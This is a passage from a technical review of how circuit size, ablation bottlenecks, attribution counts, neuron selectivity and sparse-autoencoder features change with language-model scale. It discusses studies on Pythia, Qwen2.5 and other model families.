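| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The gap between the families is much larger than any consistent effect of size. Within Pythia, the count rises with size for induction, falls for a model's own facts, and falls then rises for IOI and shared facts. As a share of all heads, it falls in every column, for example from 94% to 9% for shared facts. The choice of facts can matter more than model size. Pythia 6.9B loses its own facts after 4 ablations but loses the easier shared facts only after 93.

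These numbers show how many heads must be removed to break a behaviour, not how many take part in it. A count of 1 means the model has a bottleneck with no adequate backup, but the rest of the circuit could be any size. Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the model is enough to preserve the behaviour, so their numbers are not comparable with these.

The IOI counts also come from models that perform the task weakly. The Pythia models favoured the right name by a logit difference of only 0.29 to 0.55, compared with 3.56 for GPT-2 small in the original IOI study, so a little damage is enough to eliminate their preference.

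### Does the architecture explain the gap?

Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in their training data, training recipe and tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The prompts for the factual questions differed too, with Pythia completing plain sentences and Qwen2.5 answering questions. Because the comparison includes only one model family for each attention design, any other difference between them could explain the results. Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require matched models trained with and without it.

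Sharing keys and values may also create the bottleneck by changing how many heads one ablation removes. Disabling a key-value head disables every query head that depends on it, so one ablation in Qwen2.5 appears to remove six or seven query heads, compared with one in Pythia. Consistent with this, the five heads that matter most for IOI in each Qwen2.5 model are adjacent and in a single group.

When heads are counted as query heads, the IOI result for Qwen2.5 becomes 6 or 7, more than the 2 to 5 for Pythia. The induction results become as many as 14, 36 and 42, compared with 22 and 28 for the two Pythia models that can do the task. Only factual recall still looks much more concentrated in Qwen2.5. The bottleneck is useful for switching off a behaviour, but on two of the three tasks it is not evidence that fewer heads perform the task.

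In Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, the bottleneck for factual recall lies in layer 0, the first layer, as does the most important head for IOI. Every later layer depends on the first layer's output, so disabling part of it may damage the model's handling of text in general. Venkatesh disabled heads in other layers as a control and found no comparable harm. This shows that disabling just any head doesn't cause the damage, but disabling a first-layer head needed for all text would produce the same results. A better control would measure how much the same ablation harms predictions on unrelated text.

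The IOI results for Qwen2.5-1.5B also hint at wider damage. The ablation reduced the model's logit difference from 1.37 to −1.03. If the ablation had only removed information about who received the object, one would expect a difference near zero, but the model favoured the wrong name almost as strongly as it had favoured the right one.

The paper also gives inconsistent ablation counts for factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B. The table gives one, while the text gives eight in one passage and one in another. Venkatesh describes a "phase transition" between 0.5B and 1.5B, after which a single bottleneck carries all factual recall. If eight is correct, factual recall becomes much easier to break as the model grows, but if one is correct, the count stays the same and the bottleneck only moves from layer 4 to layer 0. The paper also reports the same 97.2% loss of accuracy in the 1.5B model for disabling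 one key-value head and for disabling all of layer 0.

### How many induction heads?

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* suggests that the small induction circuit does not grow with model size. It reports 3 to 6 induction heads in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, 11 in Pythia 410M, 3 each in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, and 4 in OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion for each token.

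These numbers depend on a cut-off. A head is counted if its attention to the position it should copy from is at least 50 times what a typical position would get. In Pythia 1B, 3 heads meet that cut-off, 6 meet a cut-off of 30, and 11 meet a cut-off of 10. Ablating each larger set does slightly more damage, and only ablating all 11 heads brings accuracy to zero. If all 11 are counted, Pythia 1B has as many induction heads as Pythia 410M. But in OLMo 1B, two heads with ratios above 100 perform nearly all of the induction.

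The models also do poorly on the test. Pythia 1B's top prediction was correct on only 4% of the 2,000 random sequences, and OLMo 1B's on 1%, or about 20 sequences. As a control, the study removed randomly chosen heads from the same layers of Pythia 1B. In one draw, accuracy rose from 4% to 36%, and the average over eight further draws was 8%. Since removing random heads can change accuracy this much, accuracy is weak evidence for whether a circuit has 3 heads or 11.

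This may also explain the contrast with Venkatesh's 22 ablations for induction in Pythia 1.4B. Venkatesh measured the model's loss on the correct token. Removing a few heads can eliminate the rare cases in which the model ranks that token first, yet still leave the model far better than chance at predicting it.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* also claims that 17–19% of all heads do some identifiable specialised job, whatever the model's size, which would mean that their number rises with the total number of heads. But the method classified only the top 30 of 144 heads in two smaller models and the top 80 of 384 in Pythia 410M, which limited the possible share to 20.8% in all three. Between 81% and 93% of the selected heads fitted a known type, which works out to 17–19% of all heads in each model. A second method, based on how far attention rises above a noise level, gave about 18% for Pythia 160M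 and 410M, but 26% for Pythia 1B and 5% for OLMo 1B.

Chance differences in training can also affect how widely a task is spread across a model. The study includes six copies of a 51-million-parameter model, trained from different random seeds to recall a code word from earlier in a text. In one copy, ablating four heads in the first layer cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while ablating all 32 heads in the last two layers had little effect. In another, ablating the same four first-layer heads halved accuracy, and so did ablating four heads in the last two layers. The task is therefore concentrated in one layer in the first copy but spread over three in the second. A comparison with one model per size cannot separate such differences from the effect of scale.

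### More connections, smaller share

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) counted edges in five Pythia models. In the main task, the model has to copy a token from earlier in a random sequence. After "A B C D" and some unrelated tokens, it sees "A B C" again and should predict "D". They repeated part of the study with subject–verb agreement.

They used a pruning algorithm called ACDC, which tests one edge at a time. It replaces the value the edge carries with the value from a corrupted prompt, and removes the edge permanently if the model's output changes by less than a set threshold. For copying, the table gives the average share of edges that remained and the approximate count this implies; for agreement, it gives the average count.

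| Model | Edges in model | Threshold (copying) | Share kept (copying) | Edges kept (copying) | Edges kept (agreement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 1,324 | 0.00158 | 30.9% | 410 | 30 |
| Pythia 160M | 11,467 | 0.00063 | 12.3% | 1,410 | 99 |
| Pythia 410M | 80,581 | 0.00025 | 4.4% | 3,550 | 133 |
| Pythia 1B | 10,009 | 0.00158 | 9.1% | 910 | 151 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 80,581 | 0.00063 | 2.8% | 2,260 | 386 |

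From the smallest model to the largest, the copying circuit's share of the model's edges falls from about 31% to 3%, while the number of edges in the circuit rises more than fivefold. The share falls partly because the number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, since each component can connect to all later ones. Pythia 1.4B has under eight times as many heads and MLP layers as Pythia 70M but 61 times as many edges. If each component in a circuit kept the same number of connections, the circuit's share of edges would fall even if its share of components stayed constant.

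The uneven rise in the count follows the thresholds closely. Bayat Makou and colleagues chose each model's threshold by weighing circuit size against accuracy. Pythia 410M has the strictest threshold and the largest copying circuit, while the two models with the loosest threshold have the smallest. Moving the threshold one step up or down their scale changed circuit size by a factor of two to three.

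Comparing models that share a threshold is safer. Between Pythia 70M and 1B, the edge count roughly doubles and the share falls from 31% to 9%. Between 160M and 1.4B, the count rises by 60% and the share falls from 12% to 3%. Even these pairs probably understate the growth in the count, because the circuits in the 1B and 1.4B models match the full model's output less closely than those in the smaller models. They would probably need more edges to match it equally well.

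For agreement, the number of connections in the circuit rises with each step up in model size and ends almost 13 times as high. Their share of the model's total falls from 2.3% to 0.5%, though not steadily. The thresholds again differ between models, but these circuits keep similar fractions of the full model's accuracy, on average 90–94%. The agreement results are therefore the better evidence that the number of connections grows with model size.

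### Different circuits, one mechanism

To find out whether a model copies rare and common tokens by different means, Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 15 copying circuits from each model, three for each of five groups of tokens. Four groups ranged from rare to common in the training data, and the fifth was mixed. Each extraction used fresh tokens.

The circuits suggested that computation does become more distributed as models scale. The overlap between two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. Circuits from different frequency groups overlapped by 76% in Pythia 70M and only 37% in Pythia 1.4B. But repeated extractions from the same group overlapped only slightly more, at 80% in the smaller model and 39% in the larger one.

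The edges found for only one frequency group were also not specialised. Bayat Makou and colleagues started from the edges common to all five groups, added those found for only one group, and tested the result on every group. The added edges improved accuracy on the other groups 81–97% as much as on the group they came from. They also moved internal activations from a prompt with rare tokens into one with common tokens, or the reverse. In models of 160M and above, the output followed the transferred activations at least 94% of the time, as it did when both prompts came from the same group.

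To check that their method could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. Edges specific to one route gave no benefit on the other. The differences between frequency groups therefore do not seem to reflect different computations, and the researchers call them "phantom specialization".

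Redundancy can explain how one mechanism yields many circuits. If either of two edges can carry the same information, the algorithm drops one, and the other becomes essential. Which one remains may depend on tiny differences between prompts. A single extraction therefore gives the size of one workable circuit but does not list every edge the model uses for the task.

The variation grows with model size. In Pythia 70M, 68–73% of edges appeared in all three extractions from the same frequency group, but in Pythia 1.4B only 21–27% did. We would expect this if larger models had more interchangeable routes. However, the larger model also has far more edges for the algorithm to choose between, and the circuits worked equally well on the other extractions' data at every size. Bayat Makou and colleagues say their results directly show that extraction is unstable and that several adequate circuits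 exist. Showing that the model has several independent pathways would require ablating several circuits together. They also cite experiments by Méloux and colleagues on very small networks, in which the number of equally valid explanations grew dramatically with network size.

The edges common to all five groups kept 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia 70M but only 14% in Pythia 1.4B. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five groups recovered almost all of the full circuit's accuracy in every model above 70M. Keeping only the edges shared by every extraction would therefore leave out more of the mechanism in a larger model.

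### What else changes with size

Researchers can compare circuits across sizes only on tasks that small models can do. In the study by Tigges and colleagues, every model except the smallest reached about the same final performance. Pythia 70M gets only 30–67% of the copying sequences right, so its circuit comes from a model that has only partly learned the task. Extra capacity is least useful on tasks that small models can do, so larger models may not need larger circuits for them. Tigges and colleagues think that harder tasks, which allow a greater variety of algorithms, may well show different trends.

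Depth, width and the number of heads change along with the parameter count. Bayat Makou and colleagues got similar results in their functional tests of Pythia 160M and 1B, which have about the same number of edges even though the 1B model has six times as many parameters. They consider five models too few to separate the effect of size from the effects of the network's shape or its ability at the task.

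Even with a fixed performance threshold, circuits may not be comparable across model sizes, because the search method can be less efficient in larger models. Bayat Makou and colleagues also tried EAP-IG, the method Tigges and colleagues used. To recover half of the model's copying accuracy, it needed 1.5 times as many edges as the ACDC circuit in Pythia 70M, 3 times as many in Pythia 410M and 5 times as many in Pythia 1.4B. If the same happens on other tasks, part of the growth Tigges and colleagues found comes from the method.

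The way a circuit is tested can also favour some model sizes over others. Some tests keep only the circuit's selected edges, while others keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit. For the edges common to all frequency groups, keeping every outgoing connection raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in Pythia 70M and by 85 in Pythia 1.4B. A small circuit can therefore look nearly complete in a large model because the test kept connections outside the circuit.

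The type of ablation matters in the same way. Bayat Makou and colleagues found their circuits by replacing edge values with those from corrupted prompts, and under that test the circuits worked well in every model from 160M parameters up. When they set the values to zero instead, accuracy fell to near chance in all models of 410M and above. If they had used only zero ablation, they would have concluded that copying circuits of this size stop being sufficient between 160M and 410M parameters.

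## How many components a single prediction uses

A circuit for IOI or subject–verb agreement describes how a model handles a whole family of prompts. Researchers can also study which components produce a single token in ordinary text. This doesn't require a task that models of every size can do. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) did this for models with up to 7 billion parameters. The counts range from two components to more than 200,000, depending mostly on the counting method.

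### Writing one logit as a sum

Oskin counts individual neurons and attention channels. An attention channel is one coordinate of the information that a head copies, and each head in GPT-2 small has 64 of them. Each neuron or channel $u$ adds a fixed direction $c_u$ to the residual stream, multiplied by a number $a_u$ that depends on the input. Its direct contribution to the logit of token $t$ is

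$$\kappa_u = a_u \; c_u \cdot \left(\gamma \odot \frac{U_t - \bar{U}}{\rho}\right)$$

where $U_t$ is the row of the output matrix for token $t$ and $\bar{U}$ is the average row, so $\kappa_u$ measures how much the component raises $t$ relative to an average token. The learned scale $\gamma$ and the norm $\rho$ come from the final normalisation step, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Contributions can be positive or negative. Their sum is the net push that the components give to the token.

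A natural way to measure circuit size is to count the components needed to reach 90% of the total contribution, starting with the largest. The count depends on whether the total ignores the signs of the contributions. Suppose that, of a model's 22 components, one adds 3 to the logit, one adds 2, ten add 1 each, and ten subtract 1 each. The positive contributions total 15 and the negative ones −10, for a net of 5. If we ignore the signs, the total is 25, and it takes 20 components to reach 90% of it. If we keep the signs, 90% of the net is 4.5, and the two largest contributions already exceed that.

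The absolute count includes components that push against the answer. The net count leaves out most of the components on both sides, treating them as cancelling. It can also fall when more components get involved. If three more components each subtract 1, the net drops to 2, and the largest contribution alone exceeds 90% of it. The count then falls from two to one, even though the components that support the answer haven't changed.

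### Three counts for a small model

Oskin's baseline model has the same architecture as GPT-2 small, with 46,080 neurons and attention channels. Among predictions on ordinary text that the model gave a probability of at least 30%, the median prediction needed 53 components to reach 90% of the net, but 23,971 to reach 90% of the absolute total. Counting whole attention heads instead of channels lowers the 53 to 24. The count falls as the model's confidence rises, so less certain predictions than these would need more components.

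In this model, the negative contributions add up to about 20 times the net, so the positive ones must add up to about 21 times the net. The 53 components therefore supply only about 4% of the positive total. Whether they count as the circuit depends on the effect of removing them or keeping only some of them.

Oskin removed components at the position making the prediction, largest contribution first, until the model's top token changed. Among predictions that changed, this took a median of 13 components. Removing equal numbers of random components changed the token at most 5% of the time. In a separate check on 39 predictions, 14 kept the same top token even after every component in the set that reached 90% was removed. Removal lowered the logit by only about half as much as the contributions implied, because the remaining components partly compensated.

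The next test kept a few components and set every other neuron and channel at that position to zero. A search chose which components to keep, starting with those whose removal had changed the token. If a kept component stopped firing because its inputs were gone, the search restored the components that supplied them. Once the model produced the right token again, the search removed every component that wasn't needed to produce it. The remaining set had a median of 8 components.

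Oskin ran the search on 150 predictions. He excluded the 12% for which the token's starting vector alone gave the right answer, and the search succeeded on 115 of the rest. Eight random components did not reproduce the token in any of those 115 cases, so silencing everything else does not explain the result. The eight components with the largest contributions worked only 7% of the time, so the size of a component's contribution is a poor guide to whether it belongs in a set that reproduces the token.

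These sets are not unique. When the search started from random components, it usually found another working set of similar size, and about a fifth of the time the two sets shared no components. The figure of 8 is an upper bound, since a better search might find smaller sets.

### Twelve models, up to 7 billion parameters

Oskin applied the same method to twelve models from other developers. All counts in the table are medians. The share is the 90% count divided by the total number of neurons and attention channels in the model.

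| Model | Components for 90% of the net | Share of the model | Removals that change the token | Smallest working set found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | 81 | 0.176% | 12 | 6 |
| OPT, 125M | 31 | 0.067% | 6 | 16 |
| SmolLM2, 360M | 60 | 0.053% | 8 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 71 | 0.051% | 8 | 4 |
| Gemma-3, 1B | 208 | 0.101% | 22 | 2 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 76 | 0.046% | 14 | 2 |
| Llama-3.2, 1B | 101 | 0.062% | 7 | 6 |
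| TinyLlama, 1.1B | 136 | 0.080% | 26 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 132 | 0.045% | 12 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 162 | 0.051% | 14 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 191 | 0.030% | 9 | 2 |
| Mistral, 7B | 330 | 0.056% | 34 | 2 |

Mistral's 90% count is the highest and OPT's is the lowest. They differ by a factor of 10.6 over a 56-fold range in parameters, but this compares two particular models and is not a growth rate. From GPT-2 to Qwen2.5 7B, over about the same range, the count rises only by a factor of 2.4. OPT is unusual because it is the only one of the twelve models that uses the ReLU activation function, and its contributions cancel far less than the others' do. The fall in the share also depends on which model is the starting point, since OPT's share is already close to Mistral's.

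Comparisons within a model family are more reliable. From Qwen2.5 0.5B to 7B, the count rises from 71 to 191 while the share falls from 0.051% to 0.030%. The two Llama-3.2 models show the same pattern. This matches the Pythia circuits, where larger models used more connections but a smaller share of the total.

The 90% count includes only direct effects. Oskin also traced each neuron in the set back to the components that supplied 90% of its input, then repeated this for the neurons among those components until no new components appeared. The resulting sets had 700 to 984 components in the two smallest models and 8,602 to 11,114 in the two largest. They made up 1.1–3.4% of each model, with no trend by size. So although the share of components that directly affect the prediction may fall with scale, the share in these larger sets appears not to. The resource model of scaling predicts a constant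 share for a skill, although it is not about single predictions. The tracing also stops at attention channels, whose inputs come from other positions.

The smallest working sets seem to shrink with scale, to a median of two components in both 7B models. But the search found a working set for only 32 of 60 predictions in Qwen2.5 7B and 47 of 60 in Mistral, compared with 141 of 150 in OPT. The medians exclude the remaining predictions, which may need larger sets. Many of the successes are also on easy tokens. In Gemma-3 1B, one component was enough for 49 of 134 predictions, and in a separate sample of such cases from the same model, most tokens were punctuation or function words.

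### Are the opposing contributions just housekeeping?

Oskin argues that most opposing contributions have little to do with the prediction and are a by-product of moving information between layers and keeping the residual stream organised.

To test this, Oskin compared pairs of positions in six models where the last four tokens were the same but the model confidently predicted different tokens. If the opposing contributions served to rule out particular alternatives, they should oppose the token predicted at the other position unusually strongly. But relative to that token's support, they opposed it about as strongly as they opposed other plausible tokens. Removing the eight components that opposed it most made it the top prediction in only 8–26% of pairs, and doing the same for any other token would have had a similar effect.

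This is good evidence that most of the opposition doesn't target a particular token. But some components, such as the copy-suppression heads in Pythia's IOI circuit, do suppress specific wrong answers. Counting by channel could miss such a head because it splits the head's effect into many small parts.

Leaving out negative contributions also makes it harder to explain why the top token ranked first. The runner-up's positive contributions were 94–99% as large as the top token's, but its net contribution was 63–84% as large. The components that support the top token don't explain the gap in net contribution by themselves.

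The net count can also be badly wrong. Oskin trained several copies of the baseline model that differed only in random starting weights and training data order. In one copy, four attention channels wrote nearly the same large vector at every position. These constants dominated the net, and the 90% count fell to one or two components. Removing the constant part of every component's output brought the count back to 94.

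### What the small working sets assume

Setting the other components to zero also removes those that work against the right token, which makes it easier for a small set to produce that token. When Oskin kept only the components in the 90% set and zeroed the rest, the model still predicted the right token in 33% of cases. Replacing the rest with their average outputs lowered this to 5%, and using their outputs from another input lowered it to 3%.

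Oskin also tested replacing the missing components with a linear approximation of what each layer normally does, instead of with zeros. A different search found working sets of 18 components with the approximation and 16 with zeros. So small sets can work without zeroing, but Oskin excluded the quarter of predictions for which the approximation alone gave the right token.

The tests also leave every other token position intact, so the attention channels in a small set can read information that thousands of components computed at earlier positions. In the IOI circuit, for example, the heads that detect the repeated "John" work at an earlier position, so they would not be counted. A working set of two means that only two components have to act at the final position, though the prediction may still depend on many others at earlier positions.

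The comparison excludes Pythia, the suite best suited to isolating the effect of size, because Oskin's method assumes that each layer's MLP receives the output of that layer's attention heads. In Pythia, the MLP and the attention heads instead receive the same input and run in parallel.

### Neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues used a method that also credits indirect effects. Their subject–verb agreement circuits of about 200 neurons came from relevance patching (RelP), which compares each prompt with a corrupted version. A neuron's score is

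$$\text{score}(v) = \Delta v \, \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

where $\Delta v$ is the difference in the neuron's activation between the two prompts and $m$ is the logit difference. An ordinary gradient can be misleading because the model is not linear. RelP therefore treats the nonlinear parts, such as the attention weights, as fixed at their values on that prompt when it calculates the gradient. This takes one backward pass through the model, whereas the integrated-gradients method they compared it with took ten.

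The neurons were chosen using 300 pairs of prompts for each of four sentence types. The circuits were then tested on 40 new pairs, using the original model rather than the linear approximation. The count covers only MLP neurons, because the attention heads kept working normally. The connections are much less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, it took about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness.

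They also traced single predictions in the chat version of the model. One question was what the capital of the state containing Dallas is, which requires the model to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. They kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of the model's top five logits combined, which left 257 neurons. This count can't be compared directly with the 90% counts, because the 0.5% cutoff is a minimum for each neuron rather than a target for the total.

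The researchers picked 23 of the 257 neurons for their especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or suppressing a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capitals of other states. In most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state.

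These experiments show that individual neurons can have clear roles in an 8-billion-parameter model. But the 23 neurons are a readable selection from a larger circuit and don't form a working circuit on their own. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They got similar results with Gemma 2 2B and 9B but don't report how circuit size changes with scale.

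### Does a circuit belong to its task?

A small circuit is most informative if the same components recur across examples of a task (*consistency*) and other tasks don't depend on them equally (*specificity*). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested both properties on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about colours, easy science questions, and hard science questions.

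The first version of the paper, from May 2026, covered seven models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each example, Li and Subramani selected the attention heads and MLP layers with the highest estimated importance, usually the top 10%. For most tasks and models, 40–70% of the components selected for an example were also selected for at least 97% of the examples. The circuits were therefore fairly consistent, but most were not specific to one task. In Llama-3.2-3B, ablating the addition circuit reduced accuracy on addition by 99 percentage points, and ablating another task's circuit also reduced it by 99 points on average.

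A revised version focuses on five models with up to 4 billion parameters and adds circuits made of neurons. A task's circuit now consists of the units selected in at least half of its examples. With heads and MLP layers as the units, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more on average than ablating another task's circuit. With neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. But the neuron circuits were much less consistent across examples. In Gemma-2-2B, the shared neurons made up 9.4% of a typical example's selection, compared with 91–100% for heads and layers.

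Much of the overlap between tasks comes from MLP layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were whole MLP layers. A circuit of a few dozen heads and layers may therefore look compact mainly because each layer contains thousands of neurons, which different tasks can use differently.

Li and Subramani also built circuits from SAE features in Gemma-2-2B. The average task circuit had 226 features, compared with 2,242 neurons, and the two kinds of circuit were about equally specific. But part of this tenfold difference comes from how they selected the units. They took the top 10% of all 239,616 neurons in the model, or about 24,000 per example, but the top 10% of only the features with a nonzero score, or about 1,100 to 3,100 per example.

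The IOI results show that a small task circuit can miss the features that determine the answer. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each prompt's own top features made the correct name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the right name differ from prompt to prompt.

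Oskin's working sets also vary from one prediction to the next. In each model, 79–100% of the distinct components appeared in only one prediction's set. Even if every prediction needs only a few components, explaining how a model handles a whole task may require many different sets.

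## Do neurons and features become more selective?

To find out whether larger models have more selective neurons, researchers have to compare what neurons respond to in models of different sizes. They can't infer this from circuit sizes, because a neuron in a small circuit may also respond to many unrelated features.

### Detecting a feature from a few neurons

In an early study of this kind, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a feature of the text, such as its being in French, from the neurons in one layer. Each probe could use at most $k$ neurons, with $k$ ranging from 256 down to 1. If one neuron works almost as well as 256, the model represents the feature sparsely, whereas a drop in accuracy as $k$ falls means the information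 is more spread out.

Across more than 100 features, representations became sparser on average as the models grew, but the trend depended on the kind of feature. Larger models used fewer neurons to represent programming languages and facts about people. Sparsity changed little for parts of speech and compound words. For some of the simplest features of the text, the smallest models had the sparsest representations.

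Gurnee and colleagues suggest two reasons for the mixed results. Rarer features may get their own neuron only once a model is large enough, which fits the quantization model. But a larger model can also split one broad feature among several neurons. A small model might have one neuron for text in capitals, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. A probe for capitals then needs several neurons, so the feature looks more distributed even though each neuron has become more selective.

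They also found superposition in the early layers. Three neurons in one layer responded to the phrase "social security", but each also responded to many unrelated phrases, so none identified it reliably alone. The sum of their activations, however, separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else. In the middle layers, some neurons seemed to respond to a single context, such as French text or Go code.

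Ablating one French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the 70M model but by only 0.2% in the 6.9B model. The effect is 40 times smaller, and the larger model has about 43 times as many neurons. We would expect this if the larger model spread its handling of French over proportionally more neurons, but redundancy or self-repair could also explain it. The comparison also involves only one neuron in each model.

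The probe results have limits too. A probe can detect information that the model never uses. The best single neuron may also score higher in a larger model just because there are more neurons to choose from. The researchers had to pick the features in advance, so the probes may understate selectivity in larger models if those models' neurons represent more specific features than the ones tested.

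### Matching neurons across models

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) later removed the need to choose features in advance. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, they looked for "Rosetta Neurons", which are neurons that behave alike in independently trained models. If two models with different starting weights and training data both develop a neuron that fires on the same text, that neuron probably represents something real about language.

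To find these neurons, they ran two models of similar size on the same text of about 10 million tokens and correlated the activations of every neuron in one model with those of every neuron in the other. They counted two neurons as a match only if each was the other's most correlated neuron. The pairs came from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, with models ranging from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, or 40,000 to 2 million neurons.

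The number of matched neurons, $R$, followed a power law in the number of neurons, $N$:

$$R = cN^{\alpha}$$

with $\alpha$ between about 0.5 and 0.7, depending on the families. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.6. A model with ten times the neurons then has $10^{0.6} \approx 4$ times as many matched neurons, so their share of all neurons falls to 40% of what it was. Over a 50-fold increase, roughly the range in the study, the number of matched neurons grows about tenfold and their share falls to about a fifth.

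More matches could occur by chance in larger models, so Dravid and colleagues repeated the procedure on untrained networks and found hardly any matches and no consistent trend with size. When they shuffled one model's activations so that the two models' activations no longer corresponded to the same text, only 20 to 100 matches remained, again with no consistent trend with size. The power law also held when a neuron had to match in three model families. But the matching rule sets no minimum correlation, so the count may include some weak matches.

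A similar law held for most of the vision models they tested, but not for DINOv3. They suspect extra constraints in its training changed how its neurons represent features. If so, the trend depends on how a model is trained as well as on its size.

### A widening gap between neurons

The matched neurons also became more selective in larger models. Dravid and colleagues measured this in language models by comparing the direction that each neuron writes to the residual stream with the output direction of every token in the vocabulary. They then calculated the excess kurtosis of these similarities, which is zero for a normal distribution and high when a neuron aligns strongly with a few tokens and hardly at all with the rest. In Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, average excess kurtosis rose with model size for matched neurons but stayed near zero for the others.

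In larger Pythia models, the passages that most strongly activated matched neurons came increasingly from code and mathematics. A random sample of unmatched neurons did not show this shift. Training data can't explain the difference between sizes, since all the Pythia models were trained on the same text.

One matched neuron in Pythia 6.9B was selective enough that Dravid and colleagues could use it to pick JavaScript functions from a collection in six programming languages. It achieved an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means selecting all the JavaScript and nothing else. An unmatched neuron from the same layer, which had also seemed to respond to JavaScript, scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 for random selection.

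Kurtosis is an imperfect measure of whether a neuron is monosemantic, because it is computed only from the neuron's output. A neuron that fires only on French might slightly raise the scores of thousands of French words and so have low kurtosis. A neuron with two unrelated triggers could have high kurtosis if it promotes just a few tokens. For vision models, Dravid and colleagues instead gave GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated each neuron most and asked whether one visual feature explained them all. The proportion of neurons that passed this test rose with model size among matched neurons and fell among the rest. This is more direct evidence about what neurons respond to, but it doesn't cover language models.

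An unmatched neuron isn't necessarily polysemantic either. The model families differ in their training data, so the neuron may be selective for something that only one of the models learned.

### Dividing limited capacity among features

Dravid and colleagues explain both the power law and the widening gap with a model in which features compete for a limited number of neurons. They rank features by importance and assume that the $r$-th feature's importance is proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ above 1. Each feature also has an isolation score, $s_r$, defined for the neuron that represents the feature most cleanly. The score is the variance in that neuron's activation due to the feature, divided by the variance due to everything else. A score of 3 means that the feature accounts for three quarters of the variance.

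The network then chooses the scores that maximise

$$\sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm means that isolating a badly mixed feature helps a lot, while further cleaning an already clean one helps less. The budget grows with the number of neurons because the total variance that the neurons can carry does.

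At the best allocation, a little more budget must bring the same benefit wherever the network is spending any. The benefit of raising $s_r$ slightly is $r^{-\beta}/(1+s_r)$, so this quantity must be equal for all isolated features. If $r_0$ is the rank at which isolation drops to zero, then for every more important feature

$$1+s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta}$$

The sum of the scores is roughly proportional to $r_0^{\beta}$. Since this sum must equal the budget $\kappa N$, $r_0$ grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. The features isolated enough to match across models make up a fixed fraction of those above the cut-off, so their number also grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. The measured exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to a $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2.

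The same formula predicts the gap. Because $r_0^{\beta}$ is roughly proportional to $N$, multiplying the number of neurons by ten makes $1+s_r$ about ten times as large for every feature that was already isolated. Most of the added budget therefore goes to these features. The less important features remain mixed together, and their average isolation falls towards zero as their number grows.

The fitted exponents don't test this theory, because no one has measured $\beta$ independently and any exponent below 1 corresponds to some value of $\beta$. The widening gap is better evidence, since the theory predicts it for every allowed $\beta$. Dravid and colleagues also recovered the predicted exponents in simulations, but they built the simulated neurons with the isolation scores the theory prescribes. The simulations therefore show that the matching method works, but not whether training allocates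 capacity this way.

### Recovering features spread over many neurons

When several polysemantic neurons represent a feature together, as with "social security", the feature may still correspond to a single direction in activation space. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) try to find such directions. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe an SAE as a pair of functions:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

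Here $x$ is the vector of activations, $f$ is a much longer list of feature strengths, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $f$ to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the columns form the dictionary. Training balances the reconstruction error against the number of active features. A good dictionary might have one entry for "social security" whose direction combines all three neurons, so we would count one feature but three neurons.

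In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, and Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained them on a model from the GPT-4 series. More recent releases cover entire model families. Gemma Scope 2 has SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven Qwen models with up to 35 billion parameters.

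Even so, these releases can't show whether larger models have more features, because their developers choose the dictionary sizes. Gemma Scope 2 offers the same range for all five models, from about 16,000 entries to 1 million. Most Qwen-Scope dictionaries have 16 times as many entries as the residual stream has dimensions, so they grow from 32,000 entries in a 2B model to 80,000 in a 27B one. The number of features active at once is also a training setting, and in Qwen-Scope it is 50 or 100 regardless of model size.

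### Why larger dictionaries find more features

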